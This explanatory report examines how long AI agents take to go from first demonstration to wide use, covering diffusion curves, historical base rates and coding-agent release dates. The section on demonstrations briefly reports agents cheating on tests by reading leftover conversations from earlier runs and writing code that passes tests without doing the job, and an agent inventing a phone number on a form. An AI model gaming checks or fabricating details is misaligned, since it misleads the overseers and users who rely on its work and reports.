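# How long AI agents take to go from demonstration to large-scale deployment

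## What the lag is and how it can be measured

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to take several actions toward a goal. To fix a bug, for example, an agent can search a program's files, edit one, run the tests, read the errors and try again. Companies and researchers often demonstrate agents in public before most customers can get them, and well before many people rely on them. The deployment lag is the time from the first public demonstration to a specified level of real use. Any figure for the lag has to specify that level, because "real use" can mean anything from a product being on sale to half of its market using it every week.

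### What counts as an agent

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, describes the loop these agents run. Software called the harness sends the model a task, and the model replies with either a request to use a tool or a statement that the task is complete. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it (sometimes after asking the user's permission), adds the result to the record and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies that the task is complete, even if the work is unfinished.

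A chatbot returns text for the reader to act on, while an agent can act itself. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of investing, where a language model can describe several strategies and an agent can place the trades. Coding agents also differ from code completion tools, which propose the next line or block while a programmer types. A coding agent takes a whole task, such as a bug report, and may return a finished set of changes for review. Both kinds of product can run on the same underlying model, and a company that reports "users of our AI coding tool" may be counting users of both.

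*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the field and found no generally accepted definition of an agent. OpenAI's definition is based on independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), and Anthropic's on the model directing its own process and choice of tools. Counting agents requires more concrete criteria. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 products, required among other things that a system reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools, and have write access to a computer. It excluded internal company products, limited pre-releases and agents confined to one domain. Those choices are reasonable for a catalogue, but they mean that an agent enters it only after the first part of its lag is over.

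### Where the clock starts and stops

Six dates matter, and each leaves something open that only a later one can settle.

| Date | What has to be true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | The system does a task in public at least once, under conditions its maker chose | How often it fails |
| Limited preview | Invited customers, or those on a waiting list, can try it | Whether a full release will follow |
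| General availability | Any customer in the intended market can get it without an invitation or a waiting list | Whether anyone uses it |
| Stated breadth of use | A named share of possible users uses it in a named period | How much of their work goes through it |
| Stated depth of use | A named share of users' work goes through it | Whether a person still checks every step |
| Dependable unsupervised use | Users hand over a named kind of task without watching, and the system completes it at a named rate across repeated runs and changed conditions | Whether the same holds for other tasks |

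Vendors' own labels fit this list only roughly. In GitHub's *Exploring early access releases with feature preview*, a private preview is for demonstration and testing and may be incomplete. A public preview has documentation but no guarantee of service, and a generally available product is fully tested, supported and open to all users. Since a public preview can be open to everybody, a product may be available in the table's sense months before its vendor declares general availability. A careful account gives both dates when they differ. Some previews never lead to a commercial release, and GitHub's licence terms for pre-release software allow it to drop a product at any time without releasing a commercial version.

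*AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay arguing that AI will spread at the pace of earlier technologies, separates innovation (making products) from adoption (deciding to use one) and diffusion (the social process by which adoption rises). Its example is generative AI in general. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used it, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The first number measures breadth, the share of possible users who use a product at all, and the second measures depth, how much of the work is done with it. Economists call these the extensive and intensive margins. They also use the term "adoption lag", which can be confusing because *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, uses it for the delay before a technology arrives in a given country.

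Unsupervised use needs two conditions because a customer can grant autonomy without any evidence of reliability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separable from capability, and defines five levels by the user's role. With the same model and tools, a developer can build an agent that waits for the user's approval or one that only lets the user observe. A firm could turn off every approval step on the day it buys an agent. This would show that the firm trusts the agent, perhaps recklessly, but would be little evidence of how often the agent succeeds.

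Suppose a company demonstrates an agent that files expense claims and puts it on general release 10 months later. One tenth of its market uses it within 20 months of the demonstration, and half within 44 months. Its deployment lag is 10 months to general availability, 20 months to 10% breadth and 44 months to 50% breadth. An enthusiast and a sceptic could therefore quote different figures and both be correct.

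The lag also depends on where the count starts. Reaching half the market takes 44 months from the demonstration but 34 from general release. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) counts from market entry, so anyone who uses its figures for a forecast that begins at a demonstration must add the months between the demonstration and market entry. It also matters whose demonstration is counted. If a rival had shown an agent filing expense claims 18 months earlier and then gone out of business, the lag would be 62 months for the capability and still 44 for the product.

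### The S-curve

Successful products usually spread slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as they run out of new users. The standard formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

share(t) = L / (1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

Here share(t) is the fraction of the market that uses the product at time t, and e is about 2.718. L is the ceiling, the share at which growth stops, which may be well below 100%. Growth is fastest at the midpoint t0, the date when the share reaches half of L. The growth rate k sets how steep the curve is, and is measured per month if t is in months.

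To find how long a climb takes, let p be the fraction of the ceiling that the product has reached, so that share(t) = pL. Dividing by L and rearranging gives e^(-k(t - t0)) = (1 - p)/p. Taking logarithms gives

t = t0 + (1/k) ln(p / (1 - p)).

At p = 0.1 the last term is -(ln 9)/k, and at p = 0.9 it is +(ln 9)/k. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling therefore takes 2(ln 9)/k, or about 4.4/k. At a growth rate k of 0.1 a month, that is 44 months. *Investigating international new product diffusion speed* (Hartman, Mallick and Talukdar, 2012) derives the general formula for the time between any two levels.

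The estimate of k depends on the ceiling, which is unknown for anything still spreading. The expense agent went from 10% to 50% of its market in 24 months. If everybody will eventually use it, k is about 0.092 a month, the agent is at its midpoint in month 44, and it will reach 90% in month 68. If the ceiling is 60%, then 10% and 50% of the market are one sixth and five sixths of the ceiling, k is about 0.134 a month, and growth is nearly over. Both curves fit both observations exactly. Woo and Magee avoid the problem by measuring the average speed between fixed levels (market entry to 10%, 10% to 30%, 30% to 50%) instead of fitting a curve, which doesn't require guessing the ceiling.

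Even with a known ceiling, the formula has three limits. First, it assumes that k stays constant. When Hartman and colleagues let k vary for four products in 31 countries, it was generally high at introduction, lower in the middle and higher again later. Second, the formula describes breadth better than depth. Fink and colleagues cite earlier work that found technology levels typically stop following a logistic path once the measure includes how intensively each adopter uses the technology. Third, the curve has no starting point because the share never reaches zero, however far back it is traced. The full-market curve for the expense agent therefore gives it about 4% of the market on the day of its release. The wait between demonstration and release has to be measured from dated records.

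### Base rates and missing cases

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. If 6 of 20 agents reached general availability within a year of their first demonstration, the base rate for doing so is 30%. The set of cases chosen as comparable is called the reference class, and people usually disagree most about which one to choose. The expense agent could be compared with household appliances, with office software that firms buy, or with updates to software they already have. These classes may give very different base rates, and we can't calculate which class is right.

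Woo and Magee's reference class contains 18 products that entered the US market between the early 1900s and the late 1990s, 15 of them sold to households. Every one passed 50% of its market, so the set can help estimate how fast successful products spread, but not how likely a newly demonstrated product is to succeed. This survivorship bias arises because failures leave thin records. *Beyond Adoption*, on health-care technology, cites a literature review from 2004 and 2005 that found few studies of innovations people never took up or later abandoned. *The Law of Attrition* (Eysenbach, 2005) reports that researchers studying online health programmes tended to gloss over high dropout rates or leave such trials unpublished. A failed agent demonstration probably leaves even less of a record, since it has no release date to look up.

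The other standing bias comes from products that are still spreading. Hartman and colleagues found that in 10 of their 31 countries, home computers had not reached 20% penetration by 2004, when the data ended. Those countries have no "time to 20%", so an average over the other 21 would understate the wait.

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they estimate the time from infection to symptoms during an outbreak. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two forms of it. In right censoring, the researcher sees a case begin but stops watching before it ends. In right truncation, a case enters the data only once it has ended, so the slow ones are missing. Ignoring either one makes the estimated delay too short. Truncation distorts the estimate most when cases are growing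 quickly, because most cases are then recent and only the fast ones among them have finished. Agents fit that description fairly well, since 24 of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' index came out or received major agent features in 2024 or 2025. Any list of agents that have already reached half of their market will therefore consist of fast ones.

The Kaplan-Meier method is the standard way to handle censoring. It keeps unfinished cases in the calculation for as long as they have been observed. Suppose five companies each demonstrate an agent on the same day, and after 24 months three of the agents have reached 10% of their markets, in months 12, 16 and 20. The average lag for those three is 16 months. Kaplan-Meier instead takes, each time an agent reaches 10%, the fraction of the remaining agents that are still below it, and multiplies these fractions together. Here they are 4/5,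 3/4 and 2/3, so the share of agents still below 10% first drops under half in month 20, when it falls to 2/5. The median lag is therefore 20 months. The method also works when the agents are demonstrated on different dates.

It cannot restore cases that nobody recorded. To include those cases, a researcher has to list products by demonstration date and follow them forward, as Charniga and colleagues recommend for infections. Cancelled products need separate treatment, because counting them as unfinished would assume that they could still be deployed at scale.

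### Two hard cases

Suppose a vendor switches on an agent inside software that a firm already pays for. General availability arrives in a day, because all 1,000 staff get access without a new contract, but use spreads more slowly. In the first month, 120 of them try the agent. In the third, 30 still use it every week and give it a twentieth of their work. Access is then 100%, the share who have tried the agent is 12%, weekly breadth is 3%, and the agent handles 0.15% of the firm's work (assuming equal workloads). Retention, the share of people who tried a product and still use it, is 25%.

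Outsiders would struggle to see how much an embedded agent is used. Staufer and colleagues note that people may not search for such an agent by name, which makes search volume a weaker sign of interest. Use is even harder to measure when an agent starts by itself, say on every incoming invoice, because nobody decides to use it. For these agents, counting the tasks whose results staff keep makes more sense than counting users.

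The second case is a tool that many people try and drop. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for subscribers. The Information reported that it peaked around its launch at four million weekly users, about 11% of the 35 million paying subscribers who were active each week. OpenAI had aimed for 10% of all weekly ChatGPT users, including free ones, and missed that goal. So the product either passed a 10% threshold almost at once or never reached it, depending on whether the denominator is paying subscribers or all users. Within months, weekly users had fallen below one million, or under 3% of the same 35 million, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*.

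A breadth date is a weak end point if the product holds that share of users for only a few weeks, so the date should come with a minimum period for which the share must last, and preferably with a retention figure. Eysenbach suggests a "usage half-life", the time until half of an initial group has stopped using a product. Measuring it requires following the same people, because weekly totals mix those who stay with new users. In one study of Wisconsin farmers that Eysenbach cites, as many people gave up an innovation in any given year as adopted it for the first time.

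Why users leave also matters. Eysenbach takes from the sociologist Everett Rogers a distinction between disenchantment, where people give up on a product because it disappoints them, and replacement, where they move to something better. The Decoder's account of ChatGPT Agent points mostly to disenchantment, since users did not know what it was for, or that it existed, and it had problems with speed, reliability and security. But the lag for OpenAI's agents as a group did not stop being counted when users left ChatGPT Agent. The Next Web (2026) reported that Codex, the company's coding agent, had roughly 8 million weekly users by mid-July 2026, and that more than a million of them were using it for work outside software development.

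## How long earlier technologies took to spread

### From invention to arrival in a country

Economists have measured how long inventions dating back to the eighteenth century took to spread, but usually to an end point that matters little for an AI product. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated how long 15 technologies, including ships, telephones, steelmaking and computers, took to reach 166 countries. They found an average of 45 years from invention to adoption, but the times varied widely. In their 2008 draft, the mean was 47 years and the standard deviation was 39.

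"Adoption" here means arrival in a country, not use by most people there. The economists did not look up the arrival dates in records. They inferred them from the shape of each country's growth curve, using an equation that can be simplified to

y = a + bt + c ln(t - τ - D).

Here y is the logarithm of how much the country produces with the technology (or how much of the equipment it owns) in year t, τ is the year of invention, and D is the adoption lag. The logarithm on the right climbs steeply just after year τ + D and then flattens, so the more sharply a curve is still bending, the more recent an arrival it suggests. The height a separately reflects how heavily the country uses the technology.

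A technology can reach other countries faster than earlier ones did and still be used less evenly across them. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013) found that steam and motor ships reached Indonesia 131 years after they reached Britain, while personal computers reached Vietnam only 11 years after they reached the United States. Yet the gap in use between the two countries, relative to the size of their economies, was larger for computers than for ships.

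The largest recent study, by Fink and colleagues, extended the method to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years between invention and adoption. The average covers 57% of the 2,233 country-technology pairs in their data, because they discarded estimates that were too imprecise or that put adoption more than ten years before invention. Average lags for single technologies range from 119 years for steam and motor ships to 2 years for 4G mobile networks, with personal computers at 14 years and the internet at 6.

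They also report that average lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The decline is well supported, but the 15-year figure is hard to reproduce from their own estimates. The only two technologies in those estimates invented after 2000, 3G and 4G, have average lags of 7 and 2 years. The average for all technologies invented since 1950, weighted by the number of countries for each, is between 16 and 17 years, so the 15-year figure may describe that longer period.

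Some of the fall also comes from measuring lags from different starting points. For electric cars, Fink and colleagues count from a prototype that General Motors displayed in 1973, which gives an average lag of 37 years. For solar power, they count from a cell made at Bell Labs in 1954, which gives 56 years. For mobile networks, they count from the first commercial launch, which was in Finland in 1991 for 2G, Japan in 2001 for 3G and Norway in 2009 for 4G. Those lags therefore leave out the years of laboratory work and trials before launch. The 4G data also stop in 2023, so no country could have shown a lag of more than 14 years. Even so, the decline is too long and too regular to be only an artefact of measurement. Across the whole set, lags shorten by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented, or by two thirds over a century, and Comin and Hobijn found that the same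 acceleration was under way well before computers existed.

Software sold online now reaches new countries with almost no delay. According to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days. An agent released on the web will probably reach countries as quickly. The averages of 41 and 45 years measure how long technologies took to arrive in a country, so they are poor guides to when half of office workers will use an agent.

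### From the first households to most of them

Household surveys are more relevant here. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used data on the share of US households that owned or used various technologies. Electricity took around four decades to reach 70% of households, and the telephone took about six. Later products spread faster. On the fitted trend, the time to reach 70% fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000.

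The fitted time to reach 10% of households stayed flat or even rose slightly, though Epoch AI puts no weight on the rise because there are so few technologies. If that pattern is real, only the spread from early buyers to everyone else sped up over the twentieth century. The trend also covers only technologies that became widespread, since the fit leaves out any that had not reached 70% by the end of the data.

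Extending the trends to 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, implies about 8 years to reach 10% of households, 10.5 years to reach 30%, 12 to reach 50% and 13 to reach 70%.

### Software

In 1985, Samuel Redwine and William Riddle made the best-known attempt to measure how long software technologies take to mature and spread. They followed about 17 technologies, most of which began in the 1960s and 1970s, through six phases: basic research, concept formulation, development, enhancement within the originating group, enhancement outside it, and popularisation. *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1999) reports that the technologies took an average of 17 years to go from concept formulation to the point where wide use could begin, with a range of 11 to 23 years. Once developed, a technology took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available.

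The second figure is more useful for agents. A public demonstration requires a working system, so a demonstrated agent is already near the "developed" stage. The 17-year figure starts from the concept, so it includes years of research that the agent's makers have already finished.

Pfleeger criticises the study for defining "technology" loosely. The cases include Unix (an operating system), structured programming (a way of writing code), formal verification (a research field) and an Air Force regulation. An average over such different cases is hard to interpret, because a programmer can install an operating system in an afternoon, whereas a method of working spreads only as fast as people retrain, and a regulation spreads when an authority imposes it. Pfleeger still finds the result interesting because the wait was long for every type. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and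 Software Security*, still counted the study among the most cited models of how software matures.

Pfleeger also raises the problem of whom to count, which applies directly to agents. Redwine and Riddle marked popularisation at 40% and 70% of the software community, but many tools suit only part of that community. A tool for building compilers may have reached everyone who needs it when only 2% of programmers use it. Many organisations also bought tools too early. Pfleeger describes firms that had equipped their developers with CASE tools (programs meant to automate parts of software design) that were no longer on the market by the late 1990s.

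How long an individual product seems to take to spread depends heavily on the dates chosen. Douglas Engelbart demonstrated the mouse and on-screen editing at a San Francisco conference in December 1968, and Apple's Macintosh brought a graphical interface to the mass market in 1984. In 1995, Marvin Zelkowitz asked people inside and outside NASA to pick the five technologies that had most affected their work, and 17 of 44 chose graphical interfaces. The spreadsheet took a similar time to reach the market. Richard Mattessich, an accounting scholar, described a computerised version in 1961, and in 1979 a company called Software Arts released the first one made for ordinary customers.

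Proper surveys exist for personal computers and the internet. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) used data from the US Current Population Survey, which first covered computer use at work and at home in 1984.

| Case | Clock starts | Level reached | Lag | Source for the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface | Engelbart's demonstration, 1968 | 17 of 44 people surveyed put it among their five most influential technologies, 1995 | 27 years | Pfleeger |
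| Spreadsheet | Mattessich's article, 1961 | First product for ordinary customers, 1979 | 18 years | Locklear |
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 25% of US workers use a computer for their job, 1984 | 3 years | Bick and colleagues |
| Internet, mostly through web browsers | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 60% of Americans, 2002 | 7 years | Bick and colleagues |
| New iPhone operating system (iOS 18) | Release | Half of eligible phones | 5 weeks | Epoch AI |
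| New Anthropic model, for developers who pay by use | Release | Nearly all of their paid use of Anthropic models | Within 2 months | Epoch AI |

The top two rows start from a demonstration or an idea and the others from a product, which explains much of the difference between 27 years and 3. The personal computer would look slower with an earlier start date. Three popular models, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and computers took seven years from then to reach a quarter of workers. Counting the internet from 1990, when Tim Berners-Lee wrote the first web browser, would add five years to its lag.

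Another reason the technologies in the last two rows spread quickly is that people already had the phone, the account and the payment method, and were in the habit of using them. A developer who has built a program around one model can often switch to its successor by changing a line of code.

Cloud software, which runs on the vendor's computers and reaches the customer through a browser, falls in between. Bick and colleagues quote an interview in which Aaron Levie, who founded the storage company Box, recalled how it entered firms in the early 2010s. He said employees frustrated with their official systems signed up on the web and brought the product to work, and that for perhaps the first couple of years IT departments didn't see this happening. Anyone who counted only official purchases in those years would have dated the spread of cloud storage too late.

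### Electric motors in factories

Electrification is the standard example of a technology that firms could buy decades before it paid off. The first central power stations opened in 1882. A typical factory then had one large steam engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor but kept the shaft and belts. The machines ran much as before, and the savings were modest.

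Larger gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Managers could then place machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a shaft, stop one without stopping the others, and put up lighter buildings that didn't need to hold the shafting. These changes required new floor plans, wiring and ways of supervising people, which firms had to find by trial and error. Owners of old plants that still worked had little reason to tear them down. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the 1990 article by economist Paul David that made the case famous, dates the jump in US manufacturing productivity to the 1920s. By then, about four decades after the first power stations, motors supplied slightly more than half of the power that drove factory machinery.

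A firm can add an agent without reorganising the work around it, just as factories installed that first large motor and kept the old shafts. For example, an agent might fill in expense claims while three people still approve each one. The comparison supports expecting a long wait for deep use and productivity gains. It is weak evidence about how widely agents will be adopted in the meantime, since a factory with one large motor counted as electrified. Changing an approval procedure is also cheaper than putting up a building, so the factory case may overstate how long reorganisation around an agent would take.

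### Generative AI chat

ChatGPT spread the fastest, far ahead of earlier consumer services such as Instagram and Netflix. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and it reached 100 million users within about two months according to Epoch AI, or "just a month" according to WIPO. Fink and colleagues report that the United States supplied more than 70% of the traffic at launch but around 25% a month later. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reported that the service had 700 million weekly users by September 2025, which was nearly 10% of the world's adults according to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business.

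These counts start from the release of a product that was open to everybody on its first day, but OpenAI had shown the underlying kind of model earlier, with GPT-3 in 2020. Epoch AI notes that counting from GPT-3 adds about two years to the time taken to reach 100 million users, which would still be much faster than the household trend.

National surveys give a firmer measure because they sample the whole population. Bick and colleagues' survey copies the structure of the government survey that tracked computer use in the 1980s. They survey Americans aged 18 to 64, and ask workers whether they use generative AI for their job and then whether they use it elsewhere.

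| US measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI for any purpose | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of work hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |

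The first two rows come from Bick and colleagues' series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Adoption Rate for Work*, and the others from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The share of adults using generative AI passed half in the second quarter of 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. On the household trend, that would have taken 12 years. The comparison slightly overstates AI's speed, because anyone who says they use AI counts as a user, however rarely they use it, while a household with electricity had paid for wiring.

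Three and a half years after the release, more than three in five working-age adults used generative AI, but only about one work hour in 16 involved it. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column republished by Equitable Growth, the same researchers showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones they did with AI. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used it. But fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by most of the workers who perform them, and no task was done with AI by more than 70% of them. People in the same job use AI for different parts of it, and those who had used it for six months or longer used it for more of their tasks, which suggests that workers each have to discover the uses for themselves.

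The 2025 revision of the working paper *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimated that just under 40% of adults used generative AI in late 2024 and concluded that it was spreading at work about as fast as the personal computer had. The 2026 version raised the estimate for the same period to 45% and put AI ahead of the personal computer at work. AI's lead outside work was clear throughout, with 34% using it there after two years, compared with 5% who used a computer at home three years after the IBM PC was released. Early computers were expensive and stayed on a desk, while ChatGPT had a free version that ran on phones people already owned.

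Other surveys give somewhat different levels. In a Gallup poll of 23,717 US employees in February 2026, half said they used AI in their role at least sometimes, and 28% said they used it daily or weekly (Tom's Hardware, *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*). That 28% is 11 points below the weekly figure Bick and colleagues found a few months later. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) documents large differences in adoption between the United States and Europe, and among European countries, so the US figures can't be taken as global ones.

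### Which past cases resemble an agent

If a company put an agent on general release in January 2027, each candidate class of earlier technologies would give a different estimate of when half of the company's market will use it.

| Reference class | Time from release to 50% | Date for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Update to software already installed (iOS 18) | 5 weeks | February 2027 |
| Generative AI among US adults | 2.5 years | Mid-2029 |
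| Internet among Americans | About 6 years | Early 2033 |
| US household technologies, trend extended to 2022 | 12 years | Early 2039 |
| Personal computer among US adults | About 14 years | Early 2041 |

The internet and computer figures are straight-line interpolations between survey points that Bick and colleagues describe (20% in year two and 60% in year seven for the internet, 20% in year three and 70% in year 22 for the computer). The slowest estimate is almost 150 times as long as the fastest, or nearly six times as long without the phone update. Disagreements about how steep an S-curve is make a small difference by comparison. None of the dates includes the months between the agent's demonstration and its release.

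Software updates are a useful comparison for how customers get access to AI agents, but for little else. A phone installs a new operating system with little or no help, and its owner keeps using the phone as before, but a customer who gets a new agent has to find work for it.

Generative AI chat is the natural comparison for a personal agent because both run on existing hardware and reach people through accounts they already hold. WIPO names the use of existing infrastructure as one reason language models spread quickly, while electric vehicles, which need charging stations, spread slowly. But people have to trust an agent more than a chatbot before they use it, because an agent with access to their email or bank account can do damage before they notice, while a bad chatbot answer wastes a minute. The 2.5 years for chat is therefore better treated as a fast case than as the expected one.

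The computer is a closer precedent for agents inside firms, because a firm has to connect an agent to its records, decide what it may change and settle who answers for its mistakes. Employees can start using a chatbot in a browser tab on their own, as Levie described them doing with cloud storage, but that route works less well for an agent that needs permission to write to the company's accounts.

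For agents that need a regulator's approval, the slower earlier technologies are the better guide. WIPO puts the average time from discovery to approval of a genetically modified crop at 16.5 years, and agents that prescribe medicine or, like self-driving cars, can injure bystanders may face a similar wait. Approval rules also affect how fast a product spreads once it is approved. Genetically modified cotton took about 10 years to cover 80% of the cotton land in the United States but five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had streamlined its approval procedure.

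A forecaster can use several reference classes for the same agent, with software updates to estimate when people will get access, chat or the internet to estimate how widely they will use it, and computers or factory motors to estimate how deeply. Estimates of depth vary the most. For example, the share of US work hours that involve generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in about seven quarters. It would reach half of all hours in about 35 years if it kept rising in a straight line, but in a little over 10 years if it followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%.

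## From first demonstration to general release

### What a demonstration proves

On 19 May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had written an operating system, the basic software that manages a computer's memory, files, screen and keyboard. The system could run the video game Doom. According to Google (2026), the run used 93 subagents and 15,314 calls to the Gemini 3.5 Flash model, and would cost a customer $916.92.

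Google ran the project in Antigravity 2.0, its app for coding agents. One agent divided the work into milestones and assigned them, while others planned, wrote, reviewed and tried to break the code. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the managing agent saved its notes to files and launched a successor after starting a set number of helpers. A scheduled check restarted agents that had stalled. Another agent looked for cheating, since a model sometimes writes code that passes the tests without doing the job when a task is too hard.

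Google wrote that the system came "from a single prompt", with no further guidance or corrections from a human. It disclosed some weaknesses. For example, the operating system can't do floating-point arithmetic or isolate one program from another. The first complete build came suspiciously fast, and the team found that the agents had been reading undeleted conversations from earlier runs. Google then added safeguards against cheating and ran the task again.

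Three days after the announcement, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, published a reply. They called the "single prompt" claim misleading because Google says later in the same post that the prompting ran to "many thousands of lines". They also objected that Google had not defined human intervention, said how many attempts the task took, or disclosed whether anyone had restarted or approved anything during the final run. Google reported no check for copied code, though students often write small operating systems as coursework and many are online. It did not release the code, prompt or logs, so outsiders could not check for themselves.

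The objection about the prompt is a little less clear-cut than the others. Google mentions the thousands of lines while explaining how it organised the agents, so many of them may be general instructions for agents such as the planner and the reviewer, which would work equally well for another project. If so, "a single prompt" could be a fair description of what a user would type. If the lines instead explain how to build an operating system, people did much of the design. Nobody outside Google can tell which is the case without seeing the text.

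Rabanser and colleagues still concluded that the run adds to the evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. A reader commented that this was an odd conclusion to draw from a run nobody could check. That is a fair objection to Google's run taken alone, but there have been several such runs, and outsiders have examined the results of some of the others. Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions) in two weeks for about $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel, and the compiler's public issue tracker documents its faults.

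The number of attempts may be the most important figure missing from Google's account. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 - (1 - p)^k.

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. Its maker can keep trying and publish the success, but the agent will probably fail for a customer who tries it once. A demonstration shows that an agent can succeed, but not how often, unless the maker also reports the failures.

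### Open-world evaluations

Several of the same researchers had already proposed a better way to run such demonstrations in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). They argue for testing agents on a few long, messy tasks in real settings, letting people clear incidental obstacles, and reading the logs closely. Agents are more often tested on benchmarks, which are large sets of tasks that a computer grades automatically. Benchmarks can overstate what agents can do, because a developer can train a model on any task specified precisely enough to grade. They can also understate it, for instance when an agent fails because a website requires proof that the user is human. And some tasks, such as a $20,000 compiler project, are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times to get an average.

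For their own first test, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, running in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. It took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple took 10 days to approve it. The test cost about $1,000 in total. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

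People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step or a software crash, and one was due to the agent's failure to find login details it had already been given. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing. Reporting only that an agent had got an app into the App Store would have been accurate but would have omitted these details.

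Kapoor and colleagues recommend that anyone running such a test state what it measures, record every human intervention, publish the logs, monitor the agent as it works, do dry runs first and report the cost. Google reported the cost, and its auditing agent was a form of monitoring, but the company published no logs or record of interventions. Kapoor's team concedes that even a well-run test reveals little about reliability and can't rank one agent against another, because each agent gets only a few runs. They see its main use as early warning. They told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, since spammers could use the same method to submit apps in bulk.

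### Release dates of coding agents

Google released its agent team on the day of the demonstration, but only as a research preview for subscribers paying $200 a month. It warned that they would use up their weekly allowance within a couple of tasks, or even midway through the first. Such partial releases are now common, so the table below also lists who could use each product first. Most of the table's dates come from the makers' announcements.

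| Product | First showing | Who could use it first | Open to its whole intended market | Months from showing to open access | Maker declared general availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot (code completion) | June 2021 | Developers admitted to a technical preview | June 2022 | 12 | June 2022 |
| Devin | March 2024 | Customers admitted from a waiting list | December 2024 | 9 | December 2024 |
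| Claude Code | February 2025 | Users of a limited research preview | May 2025 | 3 | May 2025 |
| Codex agent | May 2025 | ChatGPT Pro, Team and Enterprise customers | June 2025 | Under 1 | October 2025 |
| Copilot CLI | September 2025 | Any paying Copilot customer | September 2025 | 0 | February 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | March 2023 | 20 firms, later about 600 | November 2023 | 7.5 | November 2023 |
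| Anthropic's computer use | October 2024 | Any developer with an Anthropic account | October 2024 | 0 | Still a beta at the end of 2025 |
| Operator, replaced by ChatGPT Agent | January 2025 | US subscribers paying $200 a month | July 2025 | 6 | Never, under the Operator name |
| Dots | September 2026 | Subscribers on higher-priced plans | December 2026 | 2 to 3 | No separate date |

GitHub Copilot, a code completion tool, is the natural comparison from before agents. GitHub launched it in beta in June 2021 (SiliconANGLE, *GitHub's AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers*, 2022) and opened it to all individual developers on 21 June 2022 for $10 a month (GitHub, 2022).

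Devin, from the start-up Cognition, was among the first coding agents to attract wide attention. Cognition announced it in March 2024 as "the world's first fully autonomous AI software engineer". ETCentric's *Startup Cognition Launches AI Software Coding Engine Devin* pointed out that the company had neither released it widely nor let outsiders test it. Nine months later, Cognition offered Devin to engineering teams from $500 a month. Its announcement, *Devin is now generally available* (2024), advised them to start with small bugs, first drafts of changes and targeted clean-ups of existing code. These tasks were much more modest than the job described in March, so Devin's general release did not end the wait for a fully autonomous engineer.

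The coding agents that followed reached customers faster. Anthropic took three months to bring Claude Code, an agent that programmers run from the command line, to general release. OpenAI opened its Codex agent to customers on its more expensive plans in May 2025 and to those on its $20 plan in June. GitHub made Copilot CLI, its own command-line agent, available to all paying Copilot customers on the day it announced the preview.

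The wait from first demonstration to open access fell from 12 months to none in about four years. The wait until companies declared their products finished changed less. OpenAI and GitHub each took about five months to go from first demonstration to declared general availability, longer than Anthropic took with Claude Code. So the wait for open access fell partly because companies began letting all their customers try unfinished products.

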